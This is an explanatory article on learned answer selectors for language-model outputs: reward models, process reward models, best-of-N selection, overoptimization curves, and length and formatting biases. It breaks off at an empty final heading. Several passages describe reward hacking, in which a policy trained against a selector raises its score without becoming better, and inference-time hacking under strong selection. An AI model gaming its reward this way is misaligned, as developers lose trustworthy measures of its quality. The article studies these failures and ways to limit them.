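# How learned answer selectors fail: surface preferences, miscalibration, search errors and collusion

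## What is a learned answer selector, and how is it used?

A learned answer selector is a trained model that scores a language model's answers so that a program can keep the best one or reward it. Language models produce text by sampling, so the same model will often give several different answers to a question, some right and some wrong, which a selector can then rank. Many papers call the selector a verifier or reward model, and call the language model that writes the answers the policy.

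Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues illustrate the task with a word problem in *Generative Verifiers* (2024). Tim cancels his cable television, which costs 60 dollars a month, and subscribes to Netflix, Hulu and Disney Plus. Netflix costs 10 dollars a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost 10 dollars each, but he gets 20% off by buying them as a bundle. How much does he save? The bundle costs 16 dollars, so the three services cost 26 dollars and he saves 34 dollars a month.

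Suppose a policy writes four answers to this problem. Answer A gets 34. Answers B and D do not account for the word "each", so they price the bundle at 8 dollars and get 42. Answer C omits the discount and gets 30. A majority vote would return 42. A selector takes the problem and the four answers as input, without the solution, and gives each answer a score.

### The kinds of selector and their training data

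An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, using GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that they released with the paper. They first fine-tuned a language model on the training problems and used it to sample 100 worked answers to each problem. A program then labelled each answer right or wrong by its final number alone, and they trained a second model on those labels to predict the probability that an answer is correct. This method doesn't need people to grade the answers, but it labels an answer as correct even when it reaches the right number through bad reasoning.

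When there is no final number to compare, developers often train the selector on preference pairs, in which a person has read two answers and marked the better one. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that answer *a* beats answer *b* as σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the selector's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts r to make the recorded preferences likely. Adding 5 to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a score ranks an answer against its rivals but doesn't estimate how likely the answer is to be right.

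A process reward model scores each step of a worked answer, and training one usually requires people to label steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), annotators marked the first step that contained a major mistake. Earlier steps were labelled correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect, which produced 9,856 step labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), annotators labelled steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. The model's score estimates the probability that the step is correct or, in Uesato and colleagues' version, that all steps so far are correct.

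A value model estimates the chance that a partial answer will end in a correct one. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labeled steps for this purpose without annotators. From each step, a language model wrote eight continuations, and a program checked how many reached the known answer. If three succeeded, the step's "soft" label is 3/8. The "hard" label records only whether any continuation succeeded, so here it is 1.

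Wang and colleagues call their model a process reward model, as does much later work, but Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that training on continuations in effect produces a value model. A step's value can differ from its correctness. A correct step can have a low value because the problem is hard and the policy rarely solves it, and a wrong step can have a high value because the policy tends to repair the mistake later. The value also depends on the policy, since a stronger one would correctly complete more of the same partial answers.

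Finally, a generative selector is a language model that writes an assessment before giving its verdict. Zhang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained theirs on written checks of right and wrong answers. Each check ended in "Yes" or "No", and the researchers kept only those with correct verdicts. An answer's score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" after writing its assessment, averaged over 32 separately sampled assessments. On the cable problem, a single example chosen for a figure, a conventional classifier gave the wrong answer 42 a score of 0.999, while the generative selector gave it 0.0015. Across the GSM8K test problems, choosing answers with a 9-billion-parameter generative selector raised the share that Gemini 1.0 Pro solved from 73% to 93.4%. Developers can also prompt an ordinary language model to judge answers without further training, but in the same experiments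 this usually worked less well on reasoning tasks.

### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use is best-of-N, which means drawing N complete answers and keeping the one with the highest score. If an outcome reward model gives answers A to D scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, best-of-4 returns A, which is correct. Park, Greenewald and colleagues point out in *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) that only the order of the scores matters for best-of-N. A selector can therefore rank answers perfectly even if its scores are poor estimates of the probability that each answer is correct.

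Score-weighted voting adds up the scores of all answers that share a final result and returns the result with the largest total. With the same four scores, 42 totals 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and beats 34, which has 0.9. The vote picks the wrong result here because two answers make the same mistake. Voting protects against a single overrated answer when wrong answers differ from one another and right answers agree.

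Combining votes with a learned selector's scores has shown small and uneven benefits. Uesato and colleagues found that it reduced final-answer error by about one percentage point, and Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain. When Wang and colleagues combined votes with step scores for a 70-billion-parameter policy, accuracy rose from 44.5% to 45.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but fell from 93.2% to 92.4% on GSM8K. The method also requires final answers that a program can match exactly, so it can't be used for essays or most advice.

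In beam search, the selector scores answers before they are complete. A search might hold four partial answers, extend each by one step in eight different ways, score the 32 results, keep the best four and repeat until the answers are finished. This can save a lot of computation on hard problems because the policy stops extending partial answers that have already gone wrong, but the search cannot recover a partial answer once it has been discarded.

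Monte Carlo tree search keeps those lines in a tree and can return to them. Each round starts from the problem and moves down the tree, favouring branches that have scored well or that the search has seldom visited. It adds a new step at the end and gets a value for it, either from a selector or by writing out the rest of the answer. It then averages that value into every step along the path, which changes where the next round will go. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, write that the ability to backtrack makes the search more effective but less efficient.

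The remaining use changes the policy itself. In reinforcement learning, the selector's score serves as a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 answers per problem, kept the one that the outcome reward model scored highest, fine-tuned the policy on the kept answers, and repeated the cycle. Wang and colleagues instead gave a reward after every step of a solution. The accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when an outcome reward model gave one reward at the end. Developers may hold the selector fixed during such training (a frozen selector) or update it along with the policy (a co-trained selector).

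### Turning step scores into one score

A process reward model gives each answer a list of step scores, which must be combined into a single number to compare answers. The rule for combining the scores can change which answer wins. The table gives invented step scores for the four answers to the cable problem, with the winner under each rule in bold.

| Answer | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product | Sum |
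|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (34, correct) | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | **0.80** | 0.640 | 1.60 |
| B (42) | 0.95, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.665** | 1.65 |
| C (30) | 0.5, 0.6, 0.99 | **0.99** | 0.50 | 0.297 | 2.09 |
| D (42) | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.078 | **3.00** |

Every rule picks a different answer from identical scores. That the minimum finds the right one is an accident of these numbers.

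Using the minimum step score treats an answer as being as weak as its weakest step. Multiplying the scores estimates the probability that every step is correct, but each further step multiplies the total by a number below 1, so long answers tend to score lower. Lightman and colleagues noted this slight bias but still preferred the product, which solved 78.2% of their test problems against 77.6% for the minimum. Adding the scores favours long answers if the scores are positive. The sum is a poor rule for choosing answers, but a reinforcement learning policy is trained to maximise this kind of sum when each step has its own reward.

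The best rule for combining step scores also depends on what the scores estimate. A value model's last score already covers the whole answer, because no steps remain to be written. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team found that the last score suits models trained on continuations, whereas the product or the minimum suits models trained on the correctness of steps. Practice still varies. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) follows earlier papers in using the product for selectors that classify steps as right or wrong and the minimum for those that output other real-valued scores. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared four rules and found that the choice significantly affected best-of-N accuracy. The maximum did badly, as one would expect, because one good step cannot make up for an error elsewhere.

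*StrictPRMBench* (2026) concludes that the model that scores the steps is only one part of the selector. Its main comparison is between the product of the step scores and their geometric mean, which removes the penalty on length. Choices flipped more often under the product in all 14 pairings of model and benchmark, but the paper does not claim that the geometric mean gives more accurate answers. Two studies that use the same process reward model may therefore have tested different selectors.

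### Coverage, selection error and reward hacking

A system that samples several answers and selects one can fail because the policy produces no correct answer, or because the selector chooses a wrong answer when a correct one is available. Coverage, the share of problems on which at least one sampled answer is correct, measures the first kind of failure. It is also the highest accuracy a selector can reach by choosing among those answers.

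The Qwen team drew eight answers per problem from a 7-billion-parameter mathematical model on seven benchmarks. On average, at least one of the eight answers was correct for 74.7% of problems, but three process reward models selected a correct answer for only 64.4% to 65.5%. On roughly one problem in ten, then, the selector chose a wrong answer when a correct one was available. Majority voting, which uses no learned selector, reached 66.2%.

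Yu and colleagues made the same division for beam search with value models. They attributed a failed search to the policy if, at some step, it had produced no partial answer that could still succeed, and to the selector if such partial answers existed but the selector discarded them all. With 7-billion-parameter policies, the selector was responsible for 77% to 89% of failed searches. The split is approximate because the researchers judged whether a partial answer could still succeed by sampling 4 or 16 continuations from it. A partial answer that could have succeeded but failed in every sample would count against the policy.

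Selection error describes the selector more directly. Take two answers of different true quality. The selection error is the probability that the worse one receives the higher score, with ties counted as one half:

ε = P(score of worse > score of better) + ½ · P(scores equal)

A perfect selector has an error of 0, and a coin toss has an error of 0.5. A selector with a low error can still choose a wrong answer. If answer B in the cable example had scored 0.95 instead of 0.6, the selector would still have ranked the correct answer above two of the other three, and its error on this problem would have been one third. But best-of-4 would have returned 42, because it returns only the highest-scoring answer.

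Training a policy against a selector can also lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without raising the quality that the score was supposed to measure. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more frequent whatever the reason for their scores, so if a selector overrates some feature, such as a confident closing line, the policy can learn to supply it. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy can exploit systematic flaws in process reward models without reasoning any better. *Fin-PRM* (2025), which develops a process reward model for financial questions, adds labels for whole answers because a policy can otherwise collect rewards for its steps without ever reaching a valid solution.

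### Origins and present use

Cobbe and colleagues, at OpenAI, established the approach for mathematical word problems in 2021 and reported that it helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. A year later, Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, compared outcome and process training on the same problems and found little difference in final answers. The error rate was 14.8% when an outcome-trained selector chose among samples and 14.1% when a process-trained one did. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used far more step labels and a policy built on GPT-4, and found that process training was clearly better on the harder MATH problems. *Math-Shepherd* then removed the need for human annotators, which let groups with small budgets train step-level selectors.

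Exact checks have since replaced learned models as the source of many rewards. In mathematics and code, a program now commonly compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. Learned reward models and model judges are used where no such check exists, for instance in creative writing, open-ended questions and complex tasks that an AI agent carries out. Yang, Fu and colleagues caution that the scores from these models remain proxies for what developers want. Some judges work from rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) tests rubric judges of 7 and 27 billion parameters and compares ways of combining their scores on the separate criteria, a problem much like combining step scores.

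Checking a mathematical answer exactly requires a known solution, which a user's new question doesn't have. Learned selectors are therefore still useful for choosing among answers, even in fields where they no longer supply the training reward. *TrajSelector* (2025) chooses among reasoning models' long solutions using the policy's internal activations at the end of each step. *Grounding the Score* (2026) reranks eight answers to questions about images. *PRO-Step* (2026) scores the steps of systems that search documents before answering, and adds the selector's score, with a weight of 0.3, to a separate estimate of each step's value.

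## Why can a selector do worse when it has more answers to choose from?

Best-of-N picks the answer that the selector scores highest, which may be right or may just be overrated. Each extra sample gives the policy another chance to produce a correct answer, but it also gives the selector another chance to greatly overrate a wrong one. Because only the highest score counts, one such mistake is enough for a wrong answer to win. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated the item's worth. Beam search makes this kind of selection at every step, and training against a score pushes the policy itself towards answers that the selector overrates.

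### A worked example

Suppose 30% of a policy's answers to a problem are correct. Another 69% are wrong, and the selector scores them below every correct answer. The remaining 1% are traps, which are wrong answers that the selector scores above every correct one. When the selector compares a correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one, it errs only if the wrong one is a trap. This happens 1 time in 70, so its selection error is about 1.4%.

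Best-of-N succeeds when the sample contains no trap and at least one correct answer. The chance of drawing no trap is 0.99^N, and the chance that all N answers are ordinary wrong ones is 0.69^N, so

accuracy = 0.99^N − 0.69^N

| N | Chance that the sample contains a trap | Coverage | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 65.7% | 64.2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 97.2% | 88.0% |
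| 30 | 26.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 100.0% | 36.6% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 100.0% | 4.9% |

Accuracy peaks at ten samples, when nearly every set already contains a correct answer. Drawing more samples then mostly adds wrong answers that the selector scores above correct ones. From N = 120 onwards, best-of-N does worse than returning one random answer, even though a correct answer is almost always available. The selection error is 1.4% in every row of the table, so testing the selector on pairs of answers would not reveal this drop in accuracy.

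In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy on their grade-school word problems rose until the selector had about 400 answers to choose from, then fell. The 400 figure comes from one early selector and isn't a general limit.

### The curve for best-of-N

A year later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in much more detail in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled pairs of a policy's answers, and the researchers trained smaller selectors, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Each selector then chose among N answers, and the gold model scored its choice. As N grew, the gold score first rose and then fell.

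They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of returned answers has moved from the distribution of the policy's own answers. For best-of-N it depends only on N:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula uses the natural logarithm and can be derived by giving each possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its score. A random answer is equally likely to have any rank. Best-of-N returns an answer of rank u with density N·u^(N−1), which concentrates near u = 1 as N grows. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the returned answers. It grows slowly, from 1.4 at N = 10 to 3.6 at N = 100, 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10.0 at N = 60,000.

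Gao and colleagues then fitted this curve to the gold score:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and R is the average gold score of the returned answers minus the policy's own average, so R is 0 at N = 1. α is the initial rate at which R rises with d, and β determines how strongly R is pulled down as selection intensifies. R peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the d at the peak and therefore four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at N = 10, all the benefit would be gone by about N = 740.

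Both α and β changed smoothly with the selector's size, and larger selectors reached better gold scores. More training data also helped, but selectors trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from selection than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000 and then tested it at up to 60,000, so it predicted the long decline before they measured it. The gold score was itself another model's score on general instructions, so the curve does not show how many mathematical answers would be wrong at a given N.

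Gao and colleagues also show that ordinary noise can't produce the fall. Suppose that a selector's score equals an answer's true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. An answer that scores s points above average is then better than average by

s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is really 1 point better on average. Such a selector exaggerates, but a higher score still means a better answer, and true quality keeps rising with N. A decline needs errors of another sort, such as the traps in the worked example, which crowd into the top of the score range.

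### When decline is inevitable

Khalaf and colleagues turn this into a general account. Write q(u) for the average true quality of answers with rank u. The expected quality of the answer that best-of-N returns is

Q(N) = ∫ q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

In the worked example, q is 0 up to rank 0.69, 1 from there to 0.99, and 0 above that, so the integral is 0.99^N − 0.69^N, as before. As N grows, nearly all the weight moves to the highest ranks, so best-of-N accuracy approaches the accuracy of the very highest-scoring answers, regardless of the accuracy at lower ranks.

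They define inference-time reward hacking as what happens when true quality falls beyond some strength of selection while the selector's score and the KL divergence keep rising. They call that strength the hacking threshold, which is N = 10 in the worked example. In their account, whether a threshold exists depends on how true quality changes with the score at the two ends of the range.

| Among the lowest scores, quality | Among the highest scores, quality | As selection strengthens, true quality |
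|---|---|---|
| rises with the score | rises with the score | keeps improving |
| rises with the score | falls with the score | improves, then declines |
| falls with the score | rises with the score | declines, then improves |
| falls with the score | falls with the score | declines from the start |

In the second row, decline is inevitable. The paper's toy example has true quality proportional to u^12 · (1 − u), which rises over most of the range of u and drops steeply at the end. If the best possible answer has quality 1, the expected quality of the returned answer is 0.19 at N = 1, 0.68 at N = 12 and 0.32 at N = 80. The peak can also lie below N = 1, in which case any selection lowers expected quality.

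The paper's further claim that Q(N) has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality is too strong as stated. If one answer in 10,000 in the worked example is both correct and scored above even the traps, with the traps' share reduced to make room, accuracy is 88% at N = 10, under 6% at N = 500 and 63% at N = 10,000, so there are two turning points. The claim holds when quality rises to a single peak along the score range and then falls. This condition matters in practice because the paper's remedy is to search for a single peak.

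### Choosing the strength of selection with HedgeTune

That remedy, HedgeTune, is a calibration that a developer runs once. It needs a set of answers for which the developer has both the selector's score and a true score, perhaps from an exact check or from a larger judge that is too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune turns the selector's scores into ranks and estimates q(u) from the true scores. It then looks for the N at which the slope of Q(N) is zero by solving

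∫ q(u) · (1 + N·ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

and rounds the solution to a whole number. In the worked example, the solution is 10.

The developer can also keep N fixed and make the selector favor high scores less strongly. Soft best-of-N picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every answer has the same chance, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. For the ranks in the worked example, with a very large N, the best λ is about 11 and gives 86% accuracy, while ordinary best-of-N would almost always be wrong. The paper adds a third method, Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random so that the developer can adjust the average strength of selection continuously.

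In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They reversed the selector's ordering at the top of the range, so the best summaries got lower scores than slightly worse ones. With only the top 5% reversed, tuned soft best-of-N raised the expected true reward by 10% over ordinary best-of-N, starting at about N = 50. Because the researchers introduced the fault themselves, this shows that the method works when they know the fault is there.

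A second experiment used errors that arose in training. The researchers trained selectors with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by an established reward model, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Reward hacking was clearer when the selector had less training data, and clearer still when a quarter of the labels were noisy. Where true reward rose and then fell, tuned soft best-of-N reached the same peak and then stayed almost level. In some runs, any selection lowered the true reward, so the best setting was to pick at random. In a few others, true reward fell or stalled and then rose at high N, as in the third row of the table.

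These selectors were tiny by current standards. In slides for the NeurIPS conference, Khalaf and colleagues report that HedgeTune also reduced reward hacking with 8-billion-parameter selectors on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two difficult multiple-choice benchmarks. But HedgeTune only finds a good stopping point, without making the selector more accurate, and it needs true scores to do so. A developer with true scores could instead try several values of N on the labelled problems and keep the best.

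### Recent results as N grows

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports best-of-N accuracy at N = 32, 64 and 128 for about fifteen existing selectors and two new ones. The new ones are generative selectors that check a solution forwards from the premises and backwards from the conclusion, and can run Python code while checking. The table gives a few of the results. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and Gaokao2023 comes from China's university entrance examination.

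| Selector | Problems | N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Verifier, 4 billion parameters | MATH500 | 73.8% | 76.2% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7 billion | MATH500 | 65.2% | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion | MATH500 | 66.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion | Gaokao2023 | 43.1% | 41.4% | 39.3% |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | MATH500 | 38.8% | 36.0% | 33.8% |
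| EurusPRM-Stage1 | GSM8K | 70.0% | 66.3% | 62.5% |

All three patterns appear within the same range of N. The last four rows also show that one selector can follow different patterns on different problem sets. The accuracy of Math-Shepherd's selector stayed level on one set and fell on another. EurusPRM-Stage1 lost accuracy on three sets but went from 20.0% to 26.7% on AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition problems. That gain is two problems and could easily be luck.

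Difficulty could still produce such a difference. If 1 answer in 100 to a hard problem is correct and 1 in 1,000 is a trap, best-of-N is most accurate with about 240 samples, where it is right 72% of the time. The best N for the easier problem in the worked example was 10. A test set mixes both kinds of problem, so average accuracy can keep rising while the selector gets steadily worse on the easy ones. The average can also stay level because gains on some problems cancel out losses on others.

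Accuracy rises while extra samples turn up well-scored correct answers faster than overrated wrong ones. It levels off when the highest-scoring answers are a stable mixture of right and wrong. If three quarters of the answers ranked above 0.99 in the worked example were correct, instead of none, accuracy would peak at 96%, then fall and settle at 75%. Accuracy keeps falling when the highest scores go mainly to wrong answers. Results up to N = 128 can't rule out a later fall for the selectors that were still improving, and Cobbe and colleagues' selector would also have looked safe at N = 128.

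### Would a better selector solve the problem?

A better selector postpones the decline. Suppose further training reduces the traps in the worked example from 1 answer in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the rest become ordinary wrong answers. Accuracy now peaks at 98% at N = 16 and is 90% at N = 100, compared with 37% for the original selector. But it falls to 37% at N = 1,000. Cutting the traps tenfold lets the developer draw about ten times as many answers before accuracy drops to the same level.

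This is enough for many uses. A developer who never draws more than 64 answers doesn't need to worry about accuracy falling at 1,000, and the Agentic Verifier's accuracy was still climbing at 128. But the decline disappears only if the highest-scoring answers are at least as good as those just below them, and average accuracy on pairs of answers does not measure that. Traps are also rare by definition. If one answer in 1,000 is a trap, a developer who checks 100 answers by hand has a 90% chance of seeing none.

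Adding a second selector can help if it makes different mistakes. In the worked example, 1 wrong answer in 70 fools the first selector. Suppose the second is fooled equally often but independently, and the developer ranks answers by the lower of their two scores. A wrong answer then has to fool both selectors to rank highly, and only about 1 in 7,000 of all answers does. If the same answers fool both, nothing improves. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) tests a similar combination, a weighted ensemble of language models and reward models, with the weights determined by a small set of reliably labeled answers. In its experiments, the ensemble improved steadily with more samples and did better than best-of-N with various single reward models. The correlation between the models' errors played a key role, as the arithmetic would suggest.

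### Would a vote solve it?

Rare traps have little effect on a majority vote, since they get only 1% of the votes in the worked example. The correct result wins with its 30% share if the ordinary wrong answers are scattered. But if half of the wrong answers share one mistake, as two did in the cable problem, that mistake gets 35% of the votes, and accuracy falls towards zero as more samples are added.

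Weighting the votes by score can correct this. If correct answers score 0.8 on average and the common mistake scores 0.5, their weighted votes are 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175, so the correct result wins. Traps with a score of 1 add only 0.01. The vote depends on the selector's average scores, which are much harder to distort than its maximum score. The correct result would still lose if the common mistake scored above 0.69 on average.

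Voting can fail on hard problems even when some of the answers are correct. If 2% of the answers are correct and 20% share one mistake, an unweighted vote over a large sample will almost never pick the correct answer. A weighted vote will pick it only if the selector scores correct answers more than ten times as high as the shared mistake. Best-of-N is appealing largely because it needs only one correct answer with a high score.

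A compromise is to let only the highest-scoring answers vote. In the worked example, with 100 samples and the top five voting, accuracy is 92% even if all the traps agree on the same wrong result, because at least three of the five would have to be traps for the vote to fail. With 300 samples and five voters, accuracy drops to 42%, so the number of voters has to grow with N. Letting the top 5% vote (15 of the 300 answers) raises accuracy to about 99%. This works because correct answers outnumber traps in the example. If traps were more common than correct answers and agreed with one another, this vote would also choose the wrong answer.

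## Do selectors prefer long and well-formatted answers?

Many selectors trained on preferences score an answer higher when it is long or contains lists and bold type, even if the content is no better. Several recent selectors instead mark down correct answers for being wordy. Either bias can cause a selector to overrate wrong answers, which undermines best-of-N. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) cites *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) for the best-known case, the finding that selectors tend to favour longer answers whether or not they are more helpful.

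### How the preference gets into the selector

Training on preference pairs minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, write out in full. In slightly simpler notation it is

L = −(1/n) · Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the question, y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and the sum runs over n pairs. The loss falls as r's score for the chosen answer rises relative to its score for the rejected one. The formula doesn't include the reason for the choice, so training will give some weight to any feature that helps predict the choice.

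Suppose a selector's only input is which answer is longer, and it adds b points to that answer's score. If the longer answer is the chosen one in a share p of the pairs, the loss is −p·log σ(b) − (1 − p)·log σ(−b). The loss is smallest when b = log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.41 points for p = 0.6 and zero only when p is one half. A real selector also uses the content, so training gives length weight only for what it predicts beyond the content. Length predicts more of what remains when the selector is worse at judging content.

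*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that in four preference datasets, chosen answers were on average 13% to 36% longer than rejected ones. Both people and GPT-4 tended to choose answers with bold type, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4's preference for these features was usually stronger, and it also favoured emojis and links, which the people did not. The length gap was smallest in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 first rated each answer on separate qualities such as honesty and helpfulness.

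Very few training pairs can create a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed all the examples that contained lists from UltraFeedback and trained a selector on the rest. It was neutral about lists, preferring them 51% of the time. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in that the preferred one had a list. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the preference for lists rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it reached 77.5%. For bold type, adding 0.7% of such pairs raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. In the added pairs p equals 1, so the loss keeps falling as b grows, and the filtered data contain no counterexamples to limit b. In ordinary data, where rejected answers have lists too, the same few pairs should have less effect.

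Longer chosen answers in the training data may not fully explain why selectors prefer length. Li and colleagues trained a standard selector on a dataset in which the chosen texts were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707). Its scores still correlated with length on a separate test, at 0.53. They conclude that the loss itself makes selectors prone to learning such shortcuts. The averages alone don't establish this, because a few very long rejected answers could raise the rejected average even if the chosen answer was longer in most pairs. The selector also started from a chat model that had already had preference training, which could have introduced the length preference.

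### What matched pairs show

To isolate the effect of format, Zhang and colleagues collected answers that contained a given feature and made a copy of each with only that feature removed. They built 200 pairs per feature and recorded how often each selector preferred the formatted version, counting ties as half. A selector that ignores the feature should score about 50%, give or take 7 points for chance. The table shows three of the six features they tested.

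| Selector | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

Five of the six selectors strongly prefer bold type, but they differ on emojis. Because they share no general preference for decoration, a developer has to test each selector separately.

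Zhang and colleagues also trained a standard selector as a baseline for their remedies, and it preferred the bold version in 89% of pairs and the list version in 92.5%. Li and colleagues, who followed the same protocol, say that the training data included deliberately biased pairs, 0.7% favouring bold and 1.4% favouring lists. If that is also true of the original experiment, the figures describe a selector with a planted bias. Li and colleagues' results for the standard selector match the earlier ones to the decimal on every measure, so they aren't an independent replication. FsfairX is better evidence of how ordinary preference data can affect a selector, and its preference for lists was much weaker.

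### Length with correctness held fixed

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether length affects how often selectors pick the correct answer. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each GSM8K problem 100 times, and took one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words, keeping the final answer the same. Each selector compared the incorrect solution with the short correct one, then with the long correct one. If length made no difference, the selector would pick the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

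| Selector | Right when the correct solution is short | Right when it is padded | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The older DeBERTa model couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were of similar length, and it chose the padded one most of the time. The four recent models were instead biased against padded solutions. Padding raised the selection error of AllenAI-Llama-8B from 19% to 44%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Fein and colleagues link this to recent selectors' training data, which developers curated to remove the preference for verbose answers. That is plausible, but the old and new models differ in many other ways. Rewriting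 the solutions to pad them may also have added muddled steps, which a selector would be right to mark down.

The recent models' scores still rose with length on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers safety and general conversation as well as reasoning, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. The experiment establishes a penalty only for padded solutions to school mathematics problems.

### Is it a bias or a reasonable preference?

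Longer answers are often better because they explain more, so annotators asked to choose the more informative answer will reasonably pick long ones. Many readers also find lists easier to use. A selector that favours long answers and lists may have learned what people want, and if so, removing the preference would make the selector worse.

A correlation between score and length can't rule out this objection, since long answers may score well because they are better. The correlation can also reflect differences between questions. Fein and colleagues scored 64 answers to each of 512 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Across five selectors, the average strength of the correlation was 0.32 with all answers pooled, but only 0.10 among answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so most of the pooled correlation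 has no effect on its choices.

Matched pairs rule out differences in content, but they don't show how much formatting adds to an answer's score. The two versions are otherwise identical, so a bonus of a hundredth of a point is enough for the formatted one to win every time. A 98% preference for bold therefore shows that the selector consistently favors bold, but not that it would choose a worse answer because of it. Treating 50% as neutral also assumes that readers don't care about layout.

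The better test puts the feature in conflict with correctness. Someone with a mathematics question may like lists or short explanations, but doesn't want a wrong answer because it is better presented. Fein and colleagues' experiment tests length this way, and RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, does something similar for style. The better answer has the more polished style in its Easy split, the worse answer does in its Hard split, and neither does in its Normal split.

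The bias is large by this test. Shinoda and colleagues report that FsfairX picked the better answer in 88% of Easy pairs but only 50% of Hard ones. GRM, a 2-billion-parameter selector, dropped from 87% to 46%. Size helped little, since a 70-billion-parameter selector that led the original RewardBench leaderboard in December 2025 dropped from 93% to 52%.

Less controlled tests can miss the problem. On the original RewardBench, GRM picked the better answer about 90% of the time, whether that answer was longer or shorter, so it appeared to have no length bias. But the pairs in that benchmark differ in many ways besides length, and those differences may have made the better answer easy to recognise.

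Essays and advice have no answer key, so the same test doesn't work on them. A developer can show readers matched pairs and compare their choices with the selector's, but that measures agreement with readers' tastes, which may also favour polish over substance.

### What the bias costs in best-of-N

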